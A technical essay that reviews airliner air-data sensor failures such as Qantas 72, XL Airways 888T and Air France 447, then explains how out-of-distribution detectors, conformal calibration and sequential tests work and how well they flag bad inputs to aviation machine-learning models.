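On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying as Malaysia Airlines flight 124 pitched up without a crew command, 240 kilometres north-west of Perth. Its airspeed indications became unreliable and the stall warning went off. The 777 has a single ADIRU with redundant parts inside it, instead of three separate units. One of its accelerometers had already failed and was out of use, but when a second failed, the software began using the first again. The ATSB attributes this to a design error that led the unit to treat a faulty accelerometer's output as valid.

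In both aircraft, a source returned to use without first passing a check, although the A330 used its unchecked sample only briefly. The obvious remedy is to check a source before readmitting it, as in the voter Davis tested, which readmits a channel after 40 consecutive good samples. On the A330 that would take 1.6 seconds, longer than the aircraft could safely fly on a held value, so the computers would have needed another source in the meantime. A permanent fault should also be recorded in memory that survives when the power goes off, because otherwise the sensor can be used again on the next flight.

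### Sensors that fail together

Voting has a different weakness, which changing the timing of a hold cannot fix. In 2008, an A320 operating as XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed near Perpignan during a check flight before its return to its owner. According to BEA's *Information Sheet I*, a summary by the French accident investigators, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed in the same position until the end of the flight.

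Two of the three angle-of-attack sensors had stopped at 4.2° and 3.7°, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. The aircraft heats the outer vanes but not the inside of the sensor bodies, where water had frozen. Healthy sensors can easily differ by 0.5°, so the two readings appeared to confirm each other. With both fixed, the median of the three could not exceed 4.2°, however close the aircraft came to a stall.

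The crew then tested the stall protection, starting at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual called for at least 10,000. The captain pulled the stick fully back, expecting the protection to activate, but it never did. The stall warning came at 99 knots from sensor 3, the healthy one, whose reading could still trigger a warning by itself. As the aircraft pitched and rolled, its measured airspeeds diverged, and the flight control system classified this as a failure of all three air data computers. It switched to a mode without automatic trim, which left the horizontal stabiliser at its full nose-up setting, and the captain did not reset it by hand. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

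The same kind of fault had triggered the protection needlessly on the A321 from Bilbao, but near Perpignan the frozen readings were too low to trigger it when it was needed.

EASA (2012), an emergency directive, reported that all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330 became blocked during a climb, which disconnected the autopilot and activated the stall protection as the Mach number rose. Investigators suspected the conical plates fitted with the sensors. Airbus had assigned essentially this scenario a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, the chance of at least one case in 28 million flight hours would be about 3%, so it is more likely that the calculation left out a shared cause. After the A321 incident, EASA's *Navigation* (2015), a directive for the A320 family, called for sensors to be replaced.

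Air France flight 447, an A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the pitot tubes, the forward-facing probes that measure airspeed. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, fault messages showed that the airspeeds from the three air data inertial reference units were inconsistent, though the units themselves had not failed. The checks had detected the problem, but there was no reliable airspeed to use instead. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the pilots recognised the loss of reliable airspeed but did not carry out the checklist for it, and that the aircraft stalled without its automatic protection.

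A validity check then added to the confusion. Electronic Design's *Air France 477 Crash Analysis* (the title misnumbers the flight) explains that the A330's computers treat angle of attack as invalid when measured airspeed is below 60 knots, which silences the stall warning. The rule is sensible on a runway, where there is too little airflow to align the vane. In a deep stall, however, the warning could stop while the aircraft was still stalled, and start again if the pilots lowered the nose and gained speed.

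### Would a detector of unusual inputs have helped?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can help only if the bad reading looks unusual and the system has a better option than using that reading.

| Case | Cause | Did the readings look unusual? | What a detector could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Unlisted failure mode, and interaction between checks | Yes | A veto on the unchecked sample |
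| Malaysia Airlines 124 | Logic that readmits a bad source | Depends on the size of the error | A second chance to exclude the accelerometer |
| XL Airways 888T, the A321 and the 2012 A330 | Common cause | Not one at a time | An alarm, if it compared several signals |
| Air France 447 | Common cause | Yes | Very little |

In the Qantas case, a range check on each angle-of-attack source would have been enough to prevent the first upset. The computers applied their limits of −10° and +30° to the averaged angle, but the same limits applied to each source would have excluded a reading of 50.6°. The second upset is a better argument for a detector, because the simulation that matched it included a spike of 16.9°, which passes the range check but is far from the 2° to 3° that is normal in cruise. A detector that scored angle of attack together with speed and altitude should have flagged it. But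 the original algorithm had also detected the first spike and started a hold, so a detector connected to the same logic, and ignored for the same single sample, would not have prevented the upset.

On Air France 447, one recorded airspeed rose from 105 to 223 knots in two seconds, an acceleration of about 3g that no airliner can produce. Any detector, including an ordinary rate check, would have flagged it. But the aircraft had no replacement for the airspeed measurement, and the crew did not clearly understand what had happened.

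The frozen vanes are hard to detect because each reading looks normal by itself, and only other signals can show that it is wrong. When the stall warning sounded near Perpignan, the nose was 18.6° above the horizon. An angle of attack of 4.2° would then mean a climb angle of 14.4°, or about 2,500 feet per minute at 99 knots. A monitor could use the formula for analytical redundancy to compare that rate with the measured vertical speed, and a learned detector given all these signals might detect the same mismatch.

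But the learned detector, unlike the formula, would depend on training data, which would include few or no moments at 99 knots with the nose that high because airliners almost never fly that way. The detector would probably raise an alarm there even if all three vanes were healthy. If the alarm caused the computers to discard the angle of attack, the aircraft would lose its stall protection just as it approached a stall.

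## How do out-of-distribution detectors work?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input x a score s(x) and raises an alarm when

s(x) > τ.

Designers usually choose the threshold τ after training, using normal inputs kept out of the training set. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) follows common practice and sets τ so that 95% of these inputs pass. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more unusual input, though many papers reverse the sign.

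The families of detectors differ in how they calculate the score. Most of them use numbers that an image classifier computes anyway. The classifier first turns the picture into a list of numbers called features, h(x), and then turns the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the K logits f₁ … f_K into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

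### Scores from the model's output

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability with its sign reversed:

s(x) = −max_k p_k.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that a classifier's top probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. The probabilities are still poor measures of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%.

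Part of the trouble is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (10, 2, 1) and (6, −2, −3) both give a top probability of 0.9995, although the network responded much more strongly to the first input. The energy score keeps that information:

s(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(f_k / T),

where T, the temperature, is usually 1. The two inputs then score −10 and −6. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a real case from a classifier of animals and vehicles. Its top probability was 1.0 for a picture of the kind it was trained on and 0.99 for a photographed house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

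The energy score is approximately the negative of the largest logit, so any input that produces very large features can look normal. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) identifies this as a basic weakness on inputs very unlike the training data.

Another variant, ODIN, raises the softmax temperature, sometimes to 1,000, and slightly alters each pixel to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It needs an extra backward and forward pass through the network. Liang, Li and Srikant tuned it on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset they tested (*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, 2017). The developer of an aircraft monitor would not have such images of unforeseen inputs, though Liang and colleagues report that the choice of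 tuning images mattered little.

### Distance from the training data

The Mahalanobis score measures how far the features lie from the nearest class in the training data:

s(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The method comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018).

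Take an example with invented numbers, a single class and two features, airspeed and angle of attack. In the training flights, airspeed averages 200 knots with a standard deviation of 20, and angle of attack averages 5° with a standard deviation of 1.5°. An aircraft needs a smaller angle when it flies faster, so the two have a correlation of −0.9. If z₁ and z₂ are the distances from the averages in standard deviations, the formula becomes

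s = (z₁² + 1.8 z₁z₂ + z₂²) / 0.19.

Suppose a vane freezes at 7.25° while the aircraft flies at 170 knots, and the aircraft then speeds up:

| Airspeed | Angle of attack | z₁ | z₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 knots | 7.25° | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 190 knots | 7.25° | −0.5 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| 200 knots | 7.25° | 0 | 1.5 | 11.8 |
| 230 knots | 7.25° | 1.5 | 1.5 | 45 |

At 230 knots, each value is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average and would pass any sensible range check, but the combination is extremely unusual. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of normal inputs score below 5.99, so a detector with that threshold would raise an alarm at about 190 knots. Raising the threshold to 27.6, which only one normal input in a million exceeds, would delay the alarm until about 217 knots.

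The same detector would also raise false alarms. A level turn at 45° of bank needs about 1.4 times the lift of straight and level flight, which at 200 knots raises the true angle of attack to roughly 7° and the score to 9.4. If the training flights contained few steep turns, an accurate reading from a working vane would exceed the lower threshold.

Real features often don't follow a normal distribution. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the length of the feature vector varies far more than the Mahalanobis method assumes. Dividing each vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance improved detection consistently across 44 models.

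The nearest-neighbour distance avoids assuming any particular shape:

s(x) = distance from h(x) to the k-th nearest feature vector in the training set.

With k = 1, a single corrupted training image would make similar corrupted images look normal, so designers usually use a larger k. The detector needs memory to store the training features and time to search them for every input.

All the scores so far depend on what the classifier computes from the input. If the network computes the same features for an unfamiliar image as for a familiar one, no score based on those features can separate them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls a detector inside the model a "filter" and one built around it a "wrapper". Filters are efficient, but their performance depends on that of the model they monitor.

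### Reconstruction, likelihood and disagreement

An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses an input x into fewer numbers and rebuilds it as x̂. The score is the reconstruction error:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖².

Since the network has learned to rebuild only normal inputs, it should tend to rebuild others less accurately. However, a smooth, featureless image, such as one of thick fog, may be easy to rebuild even if the training set contained no fog.

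A version that needs less computation works on the classifier's features. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary and scores a new feature vector by the size of the part that lies outside them. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain that normal inputs tend to have longer feature vectors, which inflates their scores, so dividing the score by the vector's length better separates normal inputs from out-of-distribution ones.

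A generative model estimates how probable each possible input is, which suggests the score

s(x) = −log p(x).

Flagging inputs that a learned density model rates as improbable can fail badly. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), models trained on pictures of animals and vehicles sometimes rated pictures of house numbers as more probable. One possible reason is that the point of highest probability density may be nothing like a typical sample. For 3,072 independent standard normal values, as many as in a small colour image, the density is highest when every value is zero, but almost every sample lies about 55 units from zero. Hendrycks and colleagues improved the models' ratings by also training on a large, varied set of unrelated images.

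An ensemble consists of several models trained separately for the same task. One measure of their disagreement is

s(x) = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probabilities),

where H = −Σ p log p is the entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly. Suppose two models estimate the probability of a person on a landing site as 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, and the score is 0.69 − 0.33, or about 0.37. If both models give 0.5, the score is zero, because they agree that the picture is ambiguous. As with redundant sensors, agreement proves little if the models share a weakness, and models trained on the same pictures may well make the same mistake.

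The table compares the costs for a classifier with 512 features and ten classes, trained on 50,000 images.

| Score | Kept from training, besides the model and threshold | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, energy | Nothing | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis | Class means and covariance, about 270,000 numbers | A few matrix operations |
| Nearest neighbour | All training features, 25.6 million numbers | Comparison with 50,000 vectors |
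| Autoencoder error | A second network | One run of that network |
| Likelihood | A generative model | At least one run of that model |
| Disagreement of five models | Four more models | Four more runs |

Recent detectors mostly combine or repair these scores. One multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training examples. Another, ReAct, caps unusually large features at a limit taken from the training data before computing a score, as *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains. No family of detectors is best for every model. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the ranking of detectors changes with the geometry of the trained features, and they used measurements of that geometry to predict which detectors to shortlist for a new model. A developer who retrains a model may therefore have to choose and test its detector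 again.

### Conformal calibration

A score of 45 means little until one knows how often normal inputs score that high. Conformal calibration finds out by counting, without assuming a normal distribution. The developer computes the scores s₁ … s_n of n normal inputs that played no part in training, and gives each new input a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of s_i ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The detector raises an alarm when p ≤ α, so the probability of an alarm on a normal input is at most α. This bound holds because a normal input's score, ranked with the n calibration scores, is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places.

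The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration inputs and the new one would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution meet this assumption, but flight data often do not, for instance if the calibration pictures come from summer and the aircraft flies in winter. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so 100,000 frames from a few flights contain much less information than 100,000 separate pictures.

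The number of calibration inputs limits how low the detector's false-alarm probability can be set. With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵ per input requires at least 99,999 calibration inputs.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. For one particular set, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution:

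rate ~ Beta(m, n + 1 − m), where m = (n + 1)α rounded down.

With 999 calibration inputs and α = 1%, the false-alarm rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, confirmed the formula by drawing 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each and measuring the false-alarm rate on more than 500,000 other images. They recommend a correction that increases the p-values so that the true rate stays below α with a chosen confidence, and argue that certification would need this kind of conservative estimate.

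The guarantee does not limit missed detections. A detector that gave every input a random score would meet it, but would catch only a fraction α of the bad inputs.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers evaluate a detector by comparing its scores on a set of normal inputs and a set of OOD inputs. The most common summary is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

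FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures a detector's performance at a single threshold. In the usual convention, which Liang and colleagues follow, "positive" means normal, so FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal inputs. The other 5% of normal inputs raise false alarms. A camera taking ten normal pictures a second would trigger one every two seconds on average.

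Papers differ on which class they treat as positive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich treat OOD inputs as positive, as do Novello and colleagues. Their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Depending on the convention, an FPR95 of 20% can mean that the detector misses a fifth of OOD inputs or rejects a fifth of normal ones. The AUROC is the same under both conventions.

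A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that aviation needs. Suppose the scores of normal and OOD inputs follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, and the AUROC is 95%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector misses 25% of OOD inputs. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises the miss rate to 78%.

### Tests on a sequence

A detector can also collect evidence over many inputs. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which dates from 1954, keeps a running total:

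C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + s_t − k),

and raises an alarm when C_t exceeds a limit h. The constant k lies between the average scores of normal and bad inputs, so the total tends to stay near zero until something changes. The conventional counter that adds two for each bad sample and subtracts one for each good sample is a simple CUSUM.

Suppose normal scores average 0, bad ones average 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A single-input threshold of 3 catches only 2.3% of bad inputs. A CUSUM that subtracts k = 0.5 from each score and raises an alarm when its running total exceeds h = 5 rises by an average of 0.5 per bad input, so it raises an alarm after about ten.

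Designers of CUSUM tests usually control the average time to a false alarm. If the test runs long enough, a false alarm is certain. A different kind of test limits the probability that a false alarm ever occurs. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe it as a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the inputs have changed. Let u_t be the fraction of normal reference scores that lie below the new score. It averages 1/2 as long as nothing has changed, so the following bet is fair:

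M_t = M_(t−1) × (1 + η(u_t − 1/2)),

where η sets the size of the bet. Wealth that cannot grow on average is called a martingale (or a supermartingale if it may shrink), and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the gambler's luck:

P(M_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. With η = 1 and every new score at rank 0.9, the wealth grows by 40% per input. It passes 1,000 after 21 inputs and a million after 42, so lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ only doubles the delay.

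A late change is harder to detect. A fixed bet loses money in normal operation, and after 1,000 normal inputs the gambler would typically have about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ left. Reaching a wealth of 1,000 would then take about 155 bad inputs instead of 21. Liu, Prinster and Orabona solve this by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers who start at different times. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and they prove that no test with this kind of guarantee can do fundamentally better. A CUSUM version instead never lets the wealth fall below 1. It would detect the change within 21 inputs, but it no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

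The choice of reference scores also matters. Some tests rank each new score among all earlier ones. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that after a change, scores from bad inputs join the comparison group and make later bad inputs look less unusual. If a lens fogged over slowly, for example, the test could come to treat foggy images as normal.

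A fixed reference set avoids the problem but represents normal inputs imperfectly, so Liu, Prinster and Orabona charge the gambler a fee that covers the possible error. With 10,000 reference scores and 99% confidence, a simple version of the fee prevents the test from detecting any change that moves the average rank by less than 1.6 percentage points. The remaining 1% chance that the error exceeds the fee also counts towards the overall false-alarm probability, however small α is.

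These guarantees assume that normal scores are independent of one another. An aircraft that flies over snow for an hour produces thousands of similar scores in a row, which could cause a false alarm.

### Comparison with conventional checks

| Learned method | Closest conventional check | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour, likelihood | Range check | Limits apply to many quantities jointly and come from data |
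| Autoencoder error | Comparison with a computed value | The computed value comes from the same input, so it is not independent |
| Ensemble disagreement | Comparison between channels | The channels are models that share one input |
| Maximum softmax probability, energy | None | The score measures how the user of the data responds to it |
| CUSUM, martingale | Persistence filter | The size of each discrepancy counts, as well as its duration |

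The single-input scores have no equivalent of a rate check or a frozen-reading check. A CUSUM or martingale would also fail to detect a camera frozen on a normal picture, unless that picture's score happened to be fairly high. A learned detector therefore still needs an ordinary stuck-signal check alongside it.

A vane monitor's threshold is in degrees, so engineers can relate it to the aircraft's behaviour. A threshold on the distance between feature vectors has no physical unit, and in general nobody can calculate how wrong a model's output may be at a given score.

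## How well do out-of-distribution detectors find the inputs that matter?

Most tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors take normal images from the dataset a classifier was trained on and OOD images from a different dataset. These tests show whether a detector can recognize unfamiliar images, but an aircraft needs a monitor that detects the images its model will get wrong. Unfamiliar images and misclassified images overlap only partly.

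### Benchmark results

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested about 40 methods under the same conditions. They divided the OOD pictures into near-OOD, which are hard to tell from the normal ones, and far-OOD, which are easier. The table gives the AUROC for two datasets that serve as the normal data. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. ASH is a newer method that discards most of the classifier's features before computing a score.

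| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

For CIFAR-10, the far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets by how hard they were for detectors, so part of the gap between the last two columns comes from that sorting.

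The near-OOD AUROCs on ImageNet are low for a safety monitor. If the detector's scores follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 78% means that a detector set to reject 5% of normal pictures misses about 70% of the near-OOD ones. The best result, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with a classifier trained on artificially altered pictures. Under the same assumption, that combination would still miss over 60%.

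A harder version of the test, full-spectrum detection, adds blurred, noisy or redrawn pictures of familiar objects, which should not cause an alarm. On ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 percentage points. The AUROC for maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and the best combination that Zhang and colleagues tried reached 69.7%. The alterations also affected the classifier, which identified 76% of the original test pictures correctly but only 54% once the altered ones were included. Some of the alarms that the benchmark counts as false were therefore probably for pictures that the classifier got wrong.

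Rankings also change from one dataset to another. Of the six detectors in the table, nearest neighbour has the best near-OOD score on CIFAR-10 and the second worst on ImageNet, while ASH moves from last place to first. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, found the same instability in newer models that match pictures with written class names. They tested seven detectors, using each of 17 datasets in turn as the normal one. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal pictures, every detector accepted at least 89% of the OOD pictures on at least one dataset. Replacing only the underlying model changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 comparisons.

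De la Jara and colleagues' explanation is that detectors measure different things. Some scores measure how strongly a picture matches its best class name (its "level"), and others measure how far that match stands out from the rest (its "sharpness"). On a dataset of bird photographs, a detector that uses level accepted 2% of OOD pictures as normal, and one that uses sharpness accepted 23%. On ImageNet, sharpness works better. On satellite images, even normal pictures match no class name sharply, so the sharpness detector did little better than chance. The researchers then built a combined detector that accepts a picture only if it looks normal on every measure. This reduced the average share of OOD pictures accepted from 42.6% to 30.5% for the sharpness detector.

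Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers set numerical requirements for a detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. Because detector rankings vary so much, such a figure would apply only to the model and the kinds of out-of-distribution input tested.

### What a detector can learn from normal data alone

Part of this instability is unavoidable, because the training data show what normal inputs look like and say nothing about the others. Fang and colleagues studied the consequences in a 2022 conference paper and then in a longer version, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Leaving aside the classifier's own mistakes on normal inputs, they judge a detector by its risk:

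risk = (1 − π) × P(alarm, given a normal input) + π × P(no alarm, given an OOD input),

where π is the share of OOD inputs. OOD detection is "learnable" for a set of possible situations if some training method gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk in all of them, given enough normal data.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is not learnable if normal and OOD inputs may overlap in any way. Suppose normal readings follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and half of all readings are bad. If the bad readings average +2 with the same spread, the best rule is to raise an alarm above +1, which misclassifies 16% of readings. If they average −2, the best rule is to raise an alarm below −1, and the first rule would miss almost every bad reading. The normal data are identical in both cases, so no training method can use them to determine which rule is better.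 Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) express this through Bayes' rule in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Whether an input x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | normal), and normal data provide information about only the denominator.

Detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that this is true even if the method may use a different amount of data for each situation, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. A finite training set always leaves gaps between its examples, and an OOD input could lie in any of them.

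Detection becomes learnable if a gap of known width τ separates normal inputs from OOD ones. The method that Garov and Chaudhuri analyse then amounts to accepting an input only if it lies within τ of a training example, which is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. Its weakness is the amount of data it needs. If each measured quantity spans ten gap widths, covering every combination takes roughly 100 examples for two quantities, a million for six and 10²⁰ for twenty. Real data usually fill only a small part of that space, which may be why detectors work as well as they do on benchmarks.

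Fang and colleagues likewise show that detection is learnable for images when the OOD images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style, which is consistent with the better far-OOD scores. But faults often develop gradually. A slowly fogging lens, for example, produces images that range from clear to useless with no gap between them.

These theorems concern performance close to the best possible in every situation, so they don't rule out detectors that work well on particular kinds of OOD input. A developer who relies on such a detector has to say which kinds those are and justify the assumption.

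### Why foreign images can look more likely than familiar ones

Generative models do not depend on a classifier's features, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that they can assign higher probability to house numbers than to the kinds of picture they were trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and calculated the average number of bits it needs to encode each value in an image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 pictures needed 3.46 bits per value, while photographs of house numbers needed only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

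Two other types of generative model failed in the same way, and so did models trained on pictures of clothing when tested on handwritten digits. The effect runs in only one direction, so a model trained on house numbers does not rate CIFAR-10 pictures as more likely than house numbers.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) explains this by the difference between density and probability. The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, so a very thin region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability. In the paper's three-dimensional example, normal data spread out in two directions and the simpler OOD data in only one. If the spread is 1 in the wide directions and 10⁻⁷ in the thin ones, and the model gives the OOD region a probability of one in a million, the density there is ten times as high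 as in the normal region. This would also explain why such models never generate house numbers, despite assigning them such high density.

Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if its likelihood is high and the data near it can vary in many directions. This method matched or beat the best existing detectors that use the same generative models. Other proposed causes are image complexity and the models' sensitivity to local pixel patterns, and *Resultant* (2024) still describes the underlying cause as unresolved.

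The failure may matter less for air data than for images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports that it was consistently rare across 47 tabular datasets, and attributes this to their fewer dimensions and weaker correlations. An air data monitor also handles few quantities, but they are strongly correlated, so only the first reason applies.

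### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Hodge and colleagues distinguish three regions in which a model is likely to fail. For a camera that locates runways, they might look like this:

| Region | Example | Can an OOD detector help? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the operational design domain (ODD) | Fog, for a model designed for clear weather | Often, though a direct weather check may be simpler |
| Inside the ODD, but poorly covered by the training data | A runway with an unusual surface | Yes, this is its main purpose |
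| Well covered by the data, but badly learned | An ordinary runway that the model puts in the wrong place | Hardly, because the picture looks familiar |

Errors on familiar inputs are the basis of an objection to OOD detection as a whole. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should reject wrong outputs, and that whether an input is unfamiliar is a poor guide to whether the output is wrong. They call the task of detecting wrong outputs out-of-model-scope detection. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true origin of every picture, in 54 combinations of dataset and classifier. Even when the OOD pictures showed objects outside the classifier's categories, so that every answer on them was wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median case, all of them on in-distribution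 pictures.

With altered pictures, the perfect detector missed more errors and rejected many correct answers. For example, one level of extra brightness reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A detector that rejected every brightened picture would discard a correct answer four times out of five.

The share of errors that an OOD detector misses also depends on how common OOD inputs are, and it could be much higher in flight. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and the model is wrong on all of them and on 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 inputs, about 10 errors come from OOD inputs and 50 from the rest, so even a perfect OOD detector would miss about 83% of the errors.

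Li and colleagues add that most detectors are poor even at finding unfamiliar inputs, because training encourages a classifier to learn only features that help separate its own classes. When they trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs largely coincided with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for dogs was 53.7%. Scores based on uncertainty have a further problem, since a normal picture with several objects can also make a classifier uncertain. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, such scores accepted more than 60% of OOD pictures on average while accepting 95% of normal ones.

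The common remedies only partly helped. Training on a set of outliers improved detection of most new kinds of object, but reduced the classifier's accuracy on altered pictures of familiar ones by more than 10%. Detection improved slowly with model size. To estimate the best any detector could do with a given model's features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both normal and OOD examples. For the largest model, it still fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect separation on the hardest dataset. They call this error irreducible, but a non-linear detector, or a separate network with its own features, might reduce it.

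The best reply to Guérin and colleagues is that developers can measure a model's error rate on familiar inputs before the aircraft flies. If the model misreads one in 10,000 test pictures, that rate should hold in service as long as the pictures in service resemble the test pictures, and the OOD detector is meant to check that they do. On this view, it is reasonable to reject an unfamiliar picture even when the model reads it correctly, because developers had no evidence that it would. The reply works only if the tested error rate is low enough for the aircraft and the detector detects the differences that affect the model. The benchmark results give little reason to assume that the detector does so.

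Judging monitors by the model's errors is also limited because researchers can count errors only on inputs they have collected and labelled. A good score on those inputs is weak evidence that a monitor will catch errors from causes nobody thought to include. A third approach is to check the evidence behind each output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a landing model's output if the internal features the model normally relies on are absent.

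### Tests on runway images

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested one monitor for each of the three regions on the same aviation task. They trained a small object-detection network to find the runway in 6,410 synthetic Google Earth images of 22 runways, then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The network was wrong on about 20% of the test images, meaning that it missed the runway, placed its outline too inaccurately or reported a runway that was not there.

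The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within a normal approach. The OOD monitor, adapted from the one that Torens and colleagues built for their drone, measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme by the standards of the training set. The third monitor compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training. Their published figures give these rates:

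| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The OOD monitor did barely better than rejecting a fifth of the images at random, which would have left the error rate at 20.2%. All three monitors together discarded 41% of the images and still left more than one error in six. Some of the rejected images that the model got right were outside the ODD, so a monitor was supposed to reject them. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

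They then added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the images by software. The OOD monitor responded strongly to most of these changes, but it rejected right and wrong images almost equally:

| Change to the images | Network's error rate | Wrong images rejected by the OOD monitor | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% |
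| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |

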